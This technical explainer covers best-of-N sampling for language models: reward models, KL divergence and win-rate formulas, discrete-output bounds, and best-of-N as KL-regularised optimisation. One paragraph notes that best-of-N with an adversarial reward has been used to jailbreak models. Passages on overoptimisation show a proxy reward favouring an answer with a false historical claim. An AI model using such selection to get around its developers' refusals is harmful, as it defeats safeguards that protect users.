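# Best-of-N sampling: how sharply to select, and how far selection moves a model from its base distribution

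## What best-of-N sampling is

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better output from a language model without further training. A program samples N responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and returns the response with the highest score. N can range from 2 to thousands. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs only samples from a model and a way to rank them. However, the score seldom measures exactly what people want, and a larger N moves the output further from what the model would ordinarily produce.

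### Models, rewards and proxies

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a distribution that depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of these conditional probabilities (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For a prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution p(y | x) over all possible responses y, and giving it the same prompt twice draws two responses from that distribution.

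The model that supplies the candidates is the *base model*, which many papers call the reference policy. Developers may have already fine-tuned it on human examples or human preferences. Sampling settings count as part of the base model because changing them changes p. These settings include temperature, which controls how strongly generation favours likely tokens.

The *reward* r(x, y) is the number that ranks the candidates. For some tasks a program can compute it directly, by running a piece of code against its tests or by checking a proof. No such check exists for a good summary or a helpful answer, so developers train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict what people would prefer. The training data are usually pairwise comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model,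 ties the probability that a person prefers response a to response b to the difference between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible under this formula. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built their reward model from a language model that could already summarise. They added an output layer that produces a single number and minimised the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)) over a large set of human judgements.

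The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change its predictions. This doesn't harm best-of-N, which uses only the order of the candidates, but it means the scores contain no threshold for "good enough". On a hard prompt where every candidate is poor, best-of-N still returns one of them. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) calls this a "least-bad" selection and proposes training reward models with an explicit option to reject all the candidates.

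A more serious limitation is that a learned score, the *proxy reward*, is used to select samples in place of the *true reward*, which is the quality people care about, such as whether a proof is correct or a summary faithful. Stiennon and colleagues measured one way in which the two differ. They asked labellers to make small edits that improved existing summaries, then checked how often their larger reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people chose the edited version. But when the edit shortened the summary, the reward model's rate dropped to 62.6%, against 76.4% for people. So a reward model can come close to human judgement on average and still be biased towards length, and a procedure that always selects the top-scoring sample will inherit that bias.

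### The procedure, run once

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write the algorithm in three lines, which come to this:

1. Draw N responses to the prompt, independently, from the base model.
2. Compute the reward of each response.
3. Return the response with the highest reward.

In an invented example with N = 4, the prompt is a request for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The four draws and their scores are as follows:

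| Draw | Response | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It reflects the colour of the sea. | −1.2 |
| 2 | Air scatters blue light much more than red, so blue reaches the eye from every part of the sky. | 1.6 |
| 3 | The atmosphere makes it look that way. | −0.3 |
| 4 | Air scatters blue light much more than red, as Isaac Newton proved in 1704, so blue reaches the eye from every part of the sky. | 2.0 |

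The procedure returns draw 4. With N = 1 it would have returned the answer about the sea, and with N = 2 or 3 it would have returned draw 2. Draw 4 has the best score but contains an error, since the explanation is Lord Rayleigh's and dates from the 1870s. By the Bradley–Terry formula, its lead of 0.4 points predicts that people would prefer it to draw 2 about 60% of the time, but a reader who knows the history would not. Raising N from 3 to 4 therefore raised the proxy reward and lowered the true one, which is a small example of overoptimisation, the stage at which sharper selection starts to do harm.

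These steps don't change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, changes them to increase the reward, which can take a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues used roughly 320 GPU-days on it for their 6.7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-N instead uses the extra compute at inference time, when the model is used, because every prompt requires N generations rather than one.

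Best-of-N sampling still steers the model, because the responses it returns follow a distribution q(y | x) that differs from the base model's distribution p. Selection only chooses among the base model's draws, so it changes how often each response appears but cannot produce one that the base model would never generate. Suppose that 30% of the base model's answers about the sky are at least as bad as the one about the sea. With four draws, best-of-N sampling returns such an answer only if all four are that bad, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or less than 1%.

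### Measuring the distance and the gain

Researchers describe the move from p to q with two numbers. The first is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the new distribution lies from the base model. To compute it, take each response's probability under q, divide by its probability under p, take the logarithm, and average the result over responses drawn from q:

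KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y | x) · log [ q(y | x) / p(y | x) ], summed over all responses y.

The unit is the *nat* when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q puts more weight on responses the base model rarely produces. Researchers generally take a small value as a sign that the model has kept the base model's other abilities.

The second number is the *win rate*, the probability that a response from the steered distribution has a higher reward than a fresh response from the base model, with ties counting as half. For y drawn from q and z drawn from p,

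win rate = P( r(x, y) > r(x, z) ) + ½ · P( r(x, y) = r(x, z) ).

A model compared with itself scores 0.5.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. The base model has two possible outputs, each with probability ½. Call one right, with reward 1, and the other wrong, with reward 0. With N = 2, the wrong output comes back only if both draws are wrong, so its probability falls to ¼ and that of the right output rises to ¾. The divergence is

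¾ · log(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼ · log(¼ ÷ ½) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

For the win rate, the selected output is right and the fresh one wrong with probability ¾ × ½ = 0.375. The two tie with probability ½, which contributes 0.25. The total is 0.625. Repeating the sums for other values of N gives:

| N | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.625 |
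| 4 | 0.94 | 0.459 | 0.719 |
| Limit of large N | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.75 |

The first row holds for any model, because with a single draw there is nothing to choose between and best-of-1 is the base model. Raising N increases the average reward but moves the model further from its base distribution, and each further gain in reward takes more divergence. Going from one draw to two adds 0.25 to the average reward for 0.131 nats, while going from two to four adds 0.19 for a further 0.328 nats. The reward here is the one used for selection, so the table doesn't show whether true quality rises with it. The divergence can't exceed log 2 in this example because there are only two outputs. A real language model has vastly more possible responses, so the divergence can keep growing for much longer, and simple formulas in N describe how fast it grows.

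### Where the method came from

Later work usually credits best-of-N sampling to two OpenAI papers. In one, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, mainly by reinforcement learning, and described best-of-N in an appendix as "a simple alternative" to it. They sampled N summaries from a model fine-tuned on human examples, scored them with the reward model and kept the best. They sent summaries selected this way, with N between 8 and 512, back to human labellers and used them as training data for the next reward model. The estimated divergence from the base model rose from 1.2 nats at N = 8 to 5.2 at N = 512, based on a formula that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper bound.

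They also used best-of-N to test metrics, raising N as high as 2,048 to find how far they could select on each metric before summary quality stopped improving. Quality peaked at a lower N with ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, than with the learned reward models, and the best summaries selected with ROUGE were worse. At the same average reward, labellers judged best-of-N summaries to be similar in quality to those from reinforcement learning, and best-of-N stayed closer to the base model in KL divergence.

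A year later, the method moved from the appendix to the main result in *WebGPT*. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations of answering questions by searching the web, then used a reward model to select among 4, 16 or 64 answers. They called this selection step rejection sampling, a name still in use. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its unselected answers 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model reached only 58%, and combining the two methods added little to selection alone. Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons why selection did better. One is specific to browsing, since 64 attempts visit many more websites and the reward model can compare what they found afterwards.

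The 68% figure also shows how much a win rate depends on the judge. If the reward model that made the selection were also the judge, the best of 64 answers would beat a fresh one about 98% of the time, because the fresh answer has a one in 65 chance of scoring highest. Part of the drop from 98% to 68% comes from people choosing inconsistently between similar answers, and part comes from error in the reward model.

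### Where it is in use now

Best-of-N is used both to answer questions and to make training data. For answering questions, it is one of the simplest ways to apply more computation to a hard problem. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic on experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its early-2025 model, in which researchers sampled several independent lines of reasoning and chose one without knowing the right answer. They could choose by majority vote, by having a second copy of the model check the work, or by using a learned scoring function. The last of these is best-of-N in the strict sense.

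*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports a finding from earlier work that supports drawing more samples: on tasks with checkable answers, the share of problems that at least one sample solves grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. That share is an upper limit on what selection can achieve, because the scorer may not choose the correct answer. According to the survey, the benefit therefore depends on a reliable selector and varied candidates. Much current work focuses on the selector. Some systems replace the reward model with the language model's own confidence, others run a knockout tournament of pairwise judgements, and one line of work reduces compute by abandoning unpromising candidates partway through.

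In the second role, developers run best-of-N over a large set of prompts and then fine-tune a model on the winning responses, which changes its weights. The aim is for a single draw from the new model to resemble the response that selection would have picked from many. Huang and colleagues describe such methods as widely used in frontier models throughout post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

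One experiment in *C2* (2026) isolates the effect of the scorer. Two reward models each picked the best of eight candidates per prompt, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was trained separately on each set of picks. Training on the stronger scorer's picks gave a win rate of 42.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, compared with 39.9% for the other scorer's. The gain is modest, and the stronger scorer took more than twice as long per example.

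Varied candidates matter just as much when best-of-N is used to select training data. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), the developers of a recommender system generated five chains of reasoning for each user history and kept the most useful one for training. The improvement came from ranking the five against each other, and it was smaller on datasets where the five had similar scores. Only discarding the histories for which no chain helped would have removed about 3% of the data and changed little.

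The procedure works the same way whatever the reward measures, and attackers have exploited this. Beirami and colleagues cite work in which best-of-N with an adversarial reward was effective for "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

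## How selection changes the base model's distribution

Best-of-N sampling uses the reward only to put the candidates in order. Doubling every score, or replacing each score with its exponential, leaves the order unchanged, so the same candidate wins. The average reward does change under such a transformation, which makes it an awkward measure of progress when the scale of the reward is arbitrary. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, treat this as the typical situation, because a person's choice between two responses reveals which is better but not by how much. (The Bradley–Terry model supplies the distances by assumption.)

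The *reward quantile* keeps the order and discards the rest. For a response y to a prompt x, it is the share of the base model's responses to that prompt that score no higher:

u(y) = P( r(x, z) ≤ r(x, y) ), for z drawn from the base model p.

A response with quantile u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the base model produces for the prompt. It could still be a poor answer to a hard question, since u measures its reward only relative to the same model's other responses. Ranking the candidates by u picks the same winner as ranking them by reward.

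### Density, win rate and divergence for continuous rewards

Suppose for now that the rewards form a continuous distribution, so that no two sampled responses tie or repeat. The quantile of a base-model response is then uniform between 0 and 1, since by definition a tenth of responses have a quantile below 0.1, and the same holds for every other fraction. In terms of quantiles, best-of-N is therefore equivalent to drawing N uniform random numbers and keeping the largest, for any prompt, model and reward.

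The largest of N numbers is below t only if all N of them are, which has probability t^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, N·u^(N−1), where the base model's density is 1 everywhere. In terms of responses,

q(y | x) = N · u(y)^(N−1) · p(y | x).

The factor N·u^(N−1) is the *likelihood ratio*, a response's probability after selection divided by its probability before. Counting gives the same factor. A response can appear in any of the N positions in the batch, and it is selected only if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). With N = 4, a response at the very top becomes four times as likely, one at u = 0.9 about 2.9 times as likely, the median response half as likely, and one at u = 0.3 about a tenth as likely.

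The win rate follows quickly. A response at quantile u beats a fresh base-model response with probability u, so the win rate is the average of u over the selected responses:

win rate = ∫ u · N·u^(N−1) du from 0 to 1 = N / (N + 1).

At N = 64 this is the 98% figure given earlier for WebGPT.

For the KL divergence, the quantity to average is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, log N + (N − 1)·log u. Since the winner's quantile is below t with probability t^N, the number u^N is itself uniform between 0 and 1. The logarithm of a uniform number averages −1, so log u averages −1/N, and

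KL(q ‖ p) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

| N | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Break-even quantile | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | – | 0% |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 47% |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 0.83 | 78% |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 | 0.94 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 0.993 | 99% |

The break-even quantile is the point where the likelihood ratio equals 1. Responses above it become more common, and those below it become rarer. The last column gives the total variation distance, which is the share of total probability that selection shifts from below that point to above it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives formulas for this distance and for KL. At N = 16, only the top 17% of responses become more common, and selection has shifted more than three-quarters of the total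 probability to them.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* includes a comparison that makes nats easier to interpret. If a program samples until a response lands in a chosen set, the KL divergence equals minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the base model. Best-of-64, at 3.17 nats, therefore has the same divergence as accepting only responses in the top 4%.

Doubling N adds log 2 − 1/(2N) nats to the KL divergence from the base model. The log 2 term appears because the top response can become twice as likely as it could before. The increase is always less than log 2 because the average winner's log-ratio is below log N by (N − 1)/N, and this shortfall grows with N. It is zero at N = 1 and a half at N = 2, and it approaches 1 for large N. Going from one draw to two therefore adds just 0.19 nats, while going from 64 to 128 adds 0.685, nearly the full 0.693. From there on, the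 divergence is close to log N − 1, so each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples, and reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000.

At 64 draws, the win rate is already close to its maximum. Moving to 1,000 draws raises it by only 1.4 percentage points and increases the divergence by another 2.7 nats. As the next section explains, though, no other rule could do much better at the same divergence.

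None of these formulas contains the reward. With continuous scores, picking the best of 64 gives 3.17 nats and a 98.5% win rate on the score used for selection, whether that score is accuracy, length or a meaningless fixed number assigned to each response. The values are also the same for every prompt, so averaging over prompts doesn't change them. The divergence measures how strongly a rule selects, regardless of what it selects for. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026), which studies how much human ratings improve when responses are selected by a proxy, also warns that rules with equal KL can have different gains.

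### No response becomes more than N times as likely

The likelihood ratio N·u^(N−1) peaks at N, for the response at the very top. That ceiling survives without the assumption of continuous rewards. Best-of-N can return a response y only if at least one of the draws is y. Each draw is y with probability p(y | x), so the chance that y appears anywhere in the batch is at most N times that, and

q(y | x) ≤ N · p(y | x).

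The argument doesn't depend on the reward, so it holds for any rule that picks one of N draws. It also holds for a whole class of responses. If the base model insults the user once in 10,000 answers, best-of-64 does so at most 64 times in 10,000, even if an attacker designed the reward to favour insults. This bound matters most for outputs that are bad and rare, which a later section covers.

Mroueh reaches the same ceiling from another direction. He bounds a family of measures called Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order α. At order 1 the measure is the KL divergence, and higher orders give more weight to the largest likelihood ratios. For best-of-N, his bound at order α is

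(1/(α − 1)) · log( N^α / (α(N − 1) + 1) ).

As α grows without limit, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the single largest ratio, and the bound becomes log N.

Best-of-N can make a response at most N times more likely, but it can make one arbitrarily less likely as N grows. At N = 16, the response with median reward is 2,048 times less likely than under the base model, and at N = 64 it almost never appears. The usual KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), barely reflects this loss because it averages over responses from the selected distribution q, where the suppressed ones are rare. Averaging over responses from the base distribution p instead gives KL(p ‖ q), which is N − 1 − log N for continuous rewards. At N = 16, this is 12.2 nats, compared with 1.84 in the usual direction. A modest value of the usual KL for best-of-N therefore rules out large increases in a response's probability, but is compatible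 with the near-total loss of responses the base model used to produce.

### Real outputs are discrete

Each response from a language model is a string of tokens with a nonzero probability, so the same response can be drawn more than once and the quantile can't be exactly uniform. Beirami and colleagues derive the exact distribution by assuming that no two different responses have the same reward and that the number of possible responses is finite.

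Their derivation is easiest to follow as a picture. Lay the responses end to end along a line from 0 to 1, lowest reward first, and give each a segment as long as its probability. Drawing a response from the base model then amounts to dropping a point on the line at random. Best-of-N drops N points and returns the response whose segment contains the rightmost one. If v is the share of base-model responses that score strictly lower than y, then y's segment runs from v to u, and

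q(y | x) = u^N − v^N.

One of their examples has three possible outputs, with base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. The cumulative probabilities are therefore 0.3, 0.9 and 1. With N = 4, the new probabilities are 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008 for the worst output, 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.648 for the middle one and 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.344 for the best. The best output is now 3.4 times as likely, within the limit of 4, while the middle one is only slightly more likely than before. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the base is 0.45 nats, while the formula for continuous rewards gives 0.64.

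When a segment is very short, u^N − v^N is close to the segment's length times N·u^(N−1), the continuous density. The continuous formulas are therefore an approximation for models that give every response a low probability.

### Why the familiar KL formula is an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues proved that, for discrete outputs, log N − (N − 1)/N is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model. Many papers had reported this formula as the exact value.

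The proof compares the two cases one segment at a time. In the continuous case the divergence is the integral of N·t^(N−1)·log(N·t^(N−1)) over the whole line, and cutting the line at the segment boundaries splits that integral into one piece per response. The real contribution of a response is q·log(q/p), which is what its piece would be if selection spread the probability q evenly across the segment. The continuous density isn't even, because it rises from the left end to the right. Levelling out a density within a segment can only lower its divergence from the uniform one, since x·log x is a convex function. Each real contribution is therefore no larger than its continuous counterpart, and adding them up gives

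KL(q ‖ p) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

The continuous formula counts a shift from the left end of a segment to the right end as movement, although both ends represent the same response. The bound holds for each prompt, so it also holds on average over any set of prompts.

Mroueh gives a second proof, which covers rewards with ties. It uses the fact that applying the same operation to two random quantities can't increase the KL divergence between their distributions (the data processing inequality). He starts with one exponentially distributed random number and the largest of N such numbers. The divergence between their distributions is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. One operation turns these numbers into rewards and another turns the rewards into responses, and neither can increase the divergence. The formula is exact if both operations can be reversed, which requires a continuous reward and a different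 score for every response. If several responses share a score, the formula is still an upper bound as long as selection doesn't change their relative frequencies, which is the case when the program breaks ties at random.

Tied rewards are common in practice. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of code scored by the share of test cases it passes, where the reward quantile isn't uniform and solutions that assume continuous rewards are approximations. The error can be large even if the model never writes the same program twice. Suppose the reward is pass or fail and the base model passes 20% of the time. At most, best-of-N can return a passing solution every time, which makes passing programs five times as likely as under the base model. The KL divergence from the base model therefore can't exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, but the standard formula, log N − (N −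 1)/N, gives 5.91 nats at N = 1,000.

Because the formula gives an upper bound on divergence, it is a safe basis for promising that a deployed system stays near its base model. It is less fair for comparing best-of-N with other methods. Beirami and colleagues point out that published curves of win rate against divergence that relied on the formula understate how well best-of-N performs, because it actually reaches the same win rate at an equal or smaller divergence.

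### When the formula is accurate and when it fails

The two-outcome model from the previous section, where the right and wrong answers each have probability ½, is an extreme case of the formula failing. At N = 4 the true divergence is 0.46 nats, but the formula gives 0.64. By N = 16 the true divergence has levelled off at its maximum of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The formula's value keeps growing with log N, so the gap grows without limit.

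The true divergence and the win rate also level off whenever the top-scoring response has a noticeable probability ε under the base model. Once N is well above 1/ε, nearly every batch contains that response, so drawing more candidates changes little. The true divergence levels off at log(1/ε). The win rate levels off at 1 − ε/2 instead of 1 because the selected response often ties with an identical fresh one. In the two-outcome model, this limit is 0.75.

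The KL formula is accurate for a prompt if batches of N draws almost never contain the same response twice and ties between different responses are also rare. The probability that two independent responses to the prompt are identical is the sum of the squared response probabilities, Σp². Gui and colleagues' general bound, applied to best-of-N, limits the formula's error to N(N − 1)·Σp² nats. Beirami and colleagues prove a bound of the same form that is twice as large. A batch contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the tighter bound is twice the expected number of identical pairs.

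The error depends heavily on response length. If a model gave each token it produced a probability of 0.9, a particular 100-token response would have a probability of about 0.00003. If all responses were like that, the error at N = 64 would be at most 0.11 nats out of 3.17. A particular 20-token response would have a probability of 0.12, and repeats would be inevitable at N = 64. A lower sampling temperature also makes repeats more common.

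For large N, these bounds are too loose to be useful. With the 100-token responses and N = 1,000, they allow an error of 26 nats, several times the formula's value. The actual error is far smaller. When Beirami and colleagues computed the divergence for models with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally likely responses, the formula stayed close to the exact value until N approached the number of responses. The win-rate formula is more robust because its error is at most (N − 1)/2 · Σp², which grows with N rather than N².

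Gui and colleagues accept the upper bound but consider the gap negligible in practice, because a language model has a vast number of possible responses, each with a low probability. That is reasonable for the open-ended dialogue they studied, but not for every prompt. Beirami and colleagues tested four prompts from a public set of instructions on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, sampled at temperature 1. Two prompts asked for open-ended text (three tips for staying healthy and a description of what a computer motherboard does). The other two asked for the capital of France and for a sentence about tomorrow's rain to be rewritten as a yes/no question. On the prompts with predictable answers, such as the one about France, the bound was already loose at around N = 20.

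They chose these prompts by hand, so the experiment shows that the problem occurs but not how often. The rewards also made the problem easier to find. One was the model's own log-likelihood, which ranks the most probable response highest and so makes ε as large as possible. The other gave short answers higher scores and produced similar results. If the reward had ranked some rare, elaborate answer about Paris highest, the formula would have stayed accurate up to a larger N.

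### Estimating the true divergence

The exact divergence needs the quantile of every possible response, which nobody can compute for a real model. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only ε, now taken as the base model's probability of the response that best-of-N actually returned. The model itself provides this number. The estimate is

(1 − ε)^N · [ log N + (N − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N ] + A · log(A/ε), where A = 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

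The estimate treats the returned response as the best one possible, represented by a segment of length ε at the right-hand end of the line, and treats everything to its left as continuous. A is the probability that at least one of the N points lands in that segment. The first term is the contribution to the divergence from the rest of the line, and the second is the contribution from the segment. If ε is tiny, the result is close to the familiar formula, log N − (N − 1)/N. If N·ε is large, it is close to log(1/ε), the correct upper limit.

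In the two-outcome model with N = 4, the estimate is 0.50 nats, which is closer to the true value of 0.46 than the formula's 0.64. The estimate and the formula differ much more when the model's answer is predictable. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and that answer also scores highest, then at N = 20 the formula gives 2.05 nats, while the estimate gives the correct value, 0.11.

The estimate never exceeds the familiar formula. It is still a conjecture that its average is always at least the true divergence, though tens of thousands of randomly generated test cases contained no exception. A simpler expression, the average of log(A/ε), is a proven upper bound, but for varied responses it is too high by almost one nat.

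A single estimate can also be far off when the best response is rare. Beirami and colleagues built a model with five outputs, in which the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. As N rises, the divergence first levels off near log 4, or 1.39 nats, because best-of-N keeps returning the second-best output. The divergence climbs again once N is large enough to find the best one. At N = 10,000, the estimate from a single run is 8.2 nats if the run finds the best output and 1.4 if it doesn't. The average over many runs is 5.68, close to the true value of 5.67, while the formula gives 8.21. Averaging is essential in such cases, and each extra run requires another N samples.

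Another estimate of the divergence uses only the selection weights, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities. It comes from earlier work on importance sampling, a technique for studying one distribution by reweighting draws from another. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, proved new bounds for the estimate and applied them to soft best-of-N, which picks among the candidates at random but favours high scores. For soft best-of-N, the estimate's average is never below the true divergence. Ordinary best-of-N is the limiting case in which all the weight goes to the top score, and the estimate becomes log(N/k), where k is the number of candidates tied for first place. If 18 of 20 answers are "Paris" and tie for the top score, the estimate is 0.11 nats. If every candidate has a different score, it is log N, which is nearly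 a nat worse than the familiar formula, so for ordinary best-of-N the estimate is useful mainly when ties are frequent.

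## Why best-of-N is a form of KL-regularised optimisation

Developers who train a model to earn a high reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Without this penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Best-of-N has no explicit penalty, but it exactly solves such a penalised problem when the reward is a particular function of a response's rank. For the raw score, it is only approximately optimal, and the shortfall depends on how the scores are distributed.

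### The objective and its solution

For one prompt, the KL-regularised objective is

J(q) = E_q[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(q ‖ p).

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from the new distribution q. The second subtracts β points of reward for every nat of divergence from the base model p. A large β keeps q close to p, while a small β allows q to move further from p to reach a higher average reward.

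The best q follows from rearranging this expression. KL divergence is itself an average over q, of log(q/p), so the two terms combine into one:

J(q) = −β · E_q[ log( q(y | x) / ( p(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ].

The quantity under q in this fraction would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, Z, fixes that and gives

p*(y | x) = p(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

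In terms of p*, the objective is

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p*).

Only the second term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so p* is the unique maximiser. p* is the *exponential tilt* of the base model, which multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its scaled reward and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

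Many papers cap the KL divergence at Δ instead of penalising it, and maximise the average reward under that cap. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the solution is again a tilt, with β set so that the divergence equals Δ.

Sampling exactly from the tilt is impractical because Z is a sum over every possible response. Generating one token at a time doesn't help, because the correct probability of the next token depends on the rewards of all the ways the text could continue (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). Reinforcement learning therefore approximates the tilt by adjusting the model's weights. Another way to approximate it is to draw many responses and keep a high-scoring one.

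### Best-of-N as an exact tilt

For continuous rewards, best-of-N multiplies the base model's probability of a response by N·u^(N−1), where u is the response's reward quantile. Writing the power as an exponential gives

q(y | x) = N · p(y | x) · e^((N−1) · log u(y)).

This is an exponential tilt in which log u takes the place of the reward and 1/(N−1) takes the place of β. The normalising constant Z is 1/N, which accounts for the factor N in front. Best-of-N is therefore the exact maximiser of

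E_q[ log u(y) ] − KL(q ‖ p) / (N − 1).

The results of the previous section confirm this. After selection, log u averages −1/N and the divergence is log N − (N−1)/N. Substituting both into the objective gives −log N/(N−1), which equals β·log Z, the highest value any distribution can reach.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, published this identity in a form that also covers discrete outputs. There the reward needs a second term,

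log u + (1/(N−1)) · log[ 1 + (v/u) + (v/u)² + … + (v/u)^(N−1) ],

where v is the share of the base model's responses that score strictly lower. The extra term allows for the same response turning up more than once in a batch. It is zero for the worst response and approaches log N/(N−1) for a rare response near the top. If every response is rare, the term is almost the same for all of them and drops out. In the earlier three-output example, with base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and N = 4, the sum in square brackets is 1 for the worst output, 1.48 for the middle one and 3.44 for the best. Ignoring it would noticeably change the distribution.

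### How much the identity shows

The identity is informative because, for continuous scores, the same reward, log u, makes best-of-N optimal for every N. The existence of some such reward would mean little by itself, since any q that puts no probability on responses the base model can't produce is optimal for r = β·log(q/p). Raising N from 4 to 64 leaves log u unchanged and only lowers the penalty on KL divergence, from 1/3 to 1/63 of a point per nat. N therefore sets the strength of the regularisation, as β does in reinforcement learning. With discrete outputs this holds only approximately, because the reward's second term changes with N.

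The reward in the identity is log u, not the raw score used to rank the candidates. Doubling every score changes the raw-score tilt but does not change log u. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* explicitly notes this difference as a limit on how far results about raw-score tilts apply to best-of-N.

Moving a response from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises log u by log 2, or 0.69, as much as moving it from the median to the top. Sessa and colleagues conclude that this reward discourages bad responses more than it encourages excellent ones. They conjecture that this property, together with the reward's insensitivity to the scale of the scores, makes it harder to exploit than a raw reward. This is plausible when a reward model gives a few responses extremely high scores, since those responses can't rank higher than first. But using ranks doesn't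 help when the reward model ranks the wrong response first.

Because the objective is explicit, a model can also learn to imitate best-of-N by optimising it directly. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, start from the divergence between the trained model and the best-of-N distribution, and derive a lower bound on their training objective. For a trained distribution π, the bound is

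(N − 1) · E_π[ log F ] − KL(π ‖ p),

where F is the share of base-model responses that score strictly lower. Apart from the treatment of ties, this is the objective above multiplied by N − 1. Models trained on the bound performed about as well as models trained on the full objective. In both methods the quantile has to be estimated by scoring a batch of base-model responses to the same prompt. Errors in that estimate matter more as N grows, because the weight depends on its (N−1)th power. Sessa and colleagues avoid a large N by training the model to imitate best-of-2, making the result the new base model, and repeating. Two rounds amount to best-of-4 of the original model, and ten rounds to best-of-1,024.

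### The tilt that maximises win rate

The log quantile is an unusual thing to want for its own sake. A more natural aim is to beat the base model as often as possible, and best-of-N comes very close to the optimum for that. With continuous rewards the win rate is the average of u, so maximising it at a fixed KL divergence is the same problem as before with u as the reward. The solution is

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · e^(c · u(y)),

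where c, which plays the part of 1/β, sets the strength of the tilt. Gui and colleagues prove this and calculate both measures. Their formulas simplify to

win rate = 1 − 1/c + 1/(e^c − 1),

KL = log c − 1 + c/(e^c − 1) − log(1 − e^(−c)).

Choosing c to match the divergence of best-of-N allows a fair comparison:

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Matching c | Best-of-N win rate | Highest possible win rate |
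|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 2.29 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4.92 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 17.03 | 94.12% | 94.13% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 65.01 | 98.46% | 98.46% |

The gap is largest at N = 2, at about 0.9 percentage points. For larger N, the optimum has a win rate of almost exactly 1 − 1/c, and the matching c is close to N + 1 + 1/(2N). Best-of-N has a win rate of 1 − 1/(N+1), so the gap shrinks roughly as 1/(2N³).

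The two rules agree because log u is nearly a straight line close to u = 1. At the 90th percentile, log u is −0.105 and u − 1 is −0.1, so tilting by either gives almost the same weights. As N grows, more of the selected responses come from this region. When N is small, the rules differ most for the best and worst responses. At N = 2, the optimal tilt makes the top response 2.55 times as likely and reduces the worst to 26% of its original probability. Best-of-2 makes the top response twice as likely and reduces the worst response's probability to zero. No rule that picks one of two draws can match the optimum exactly, because it can at most double a response's probability.

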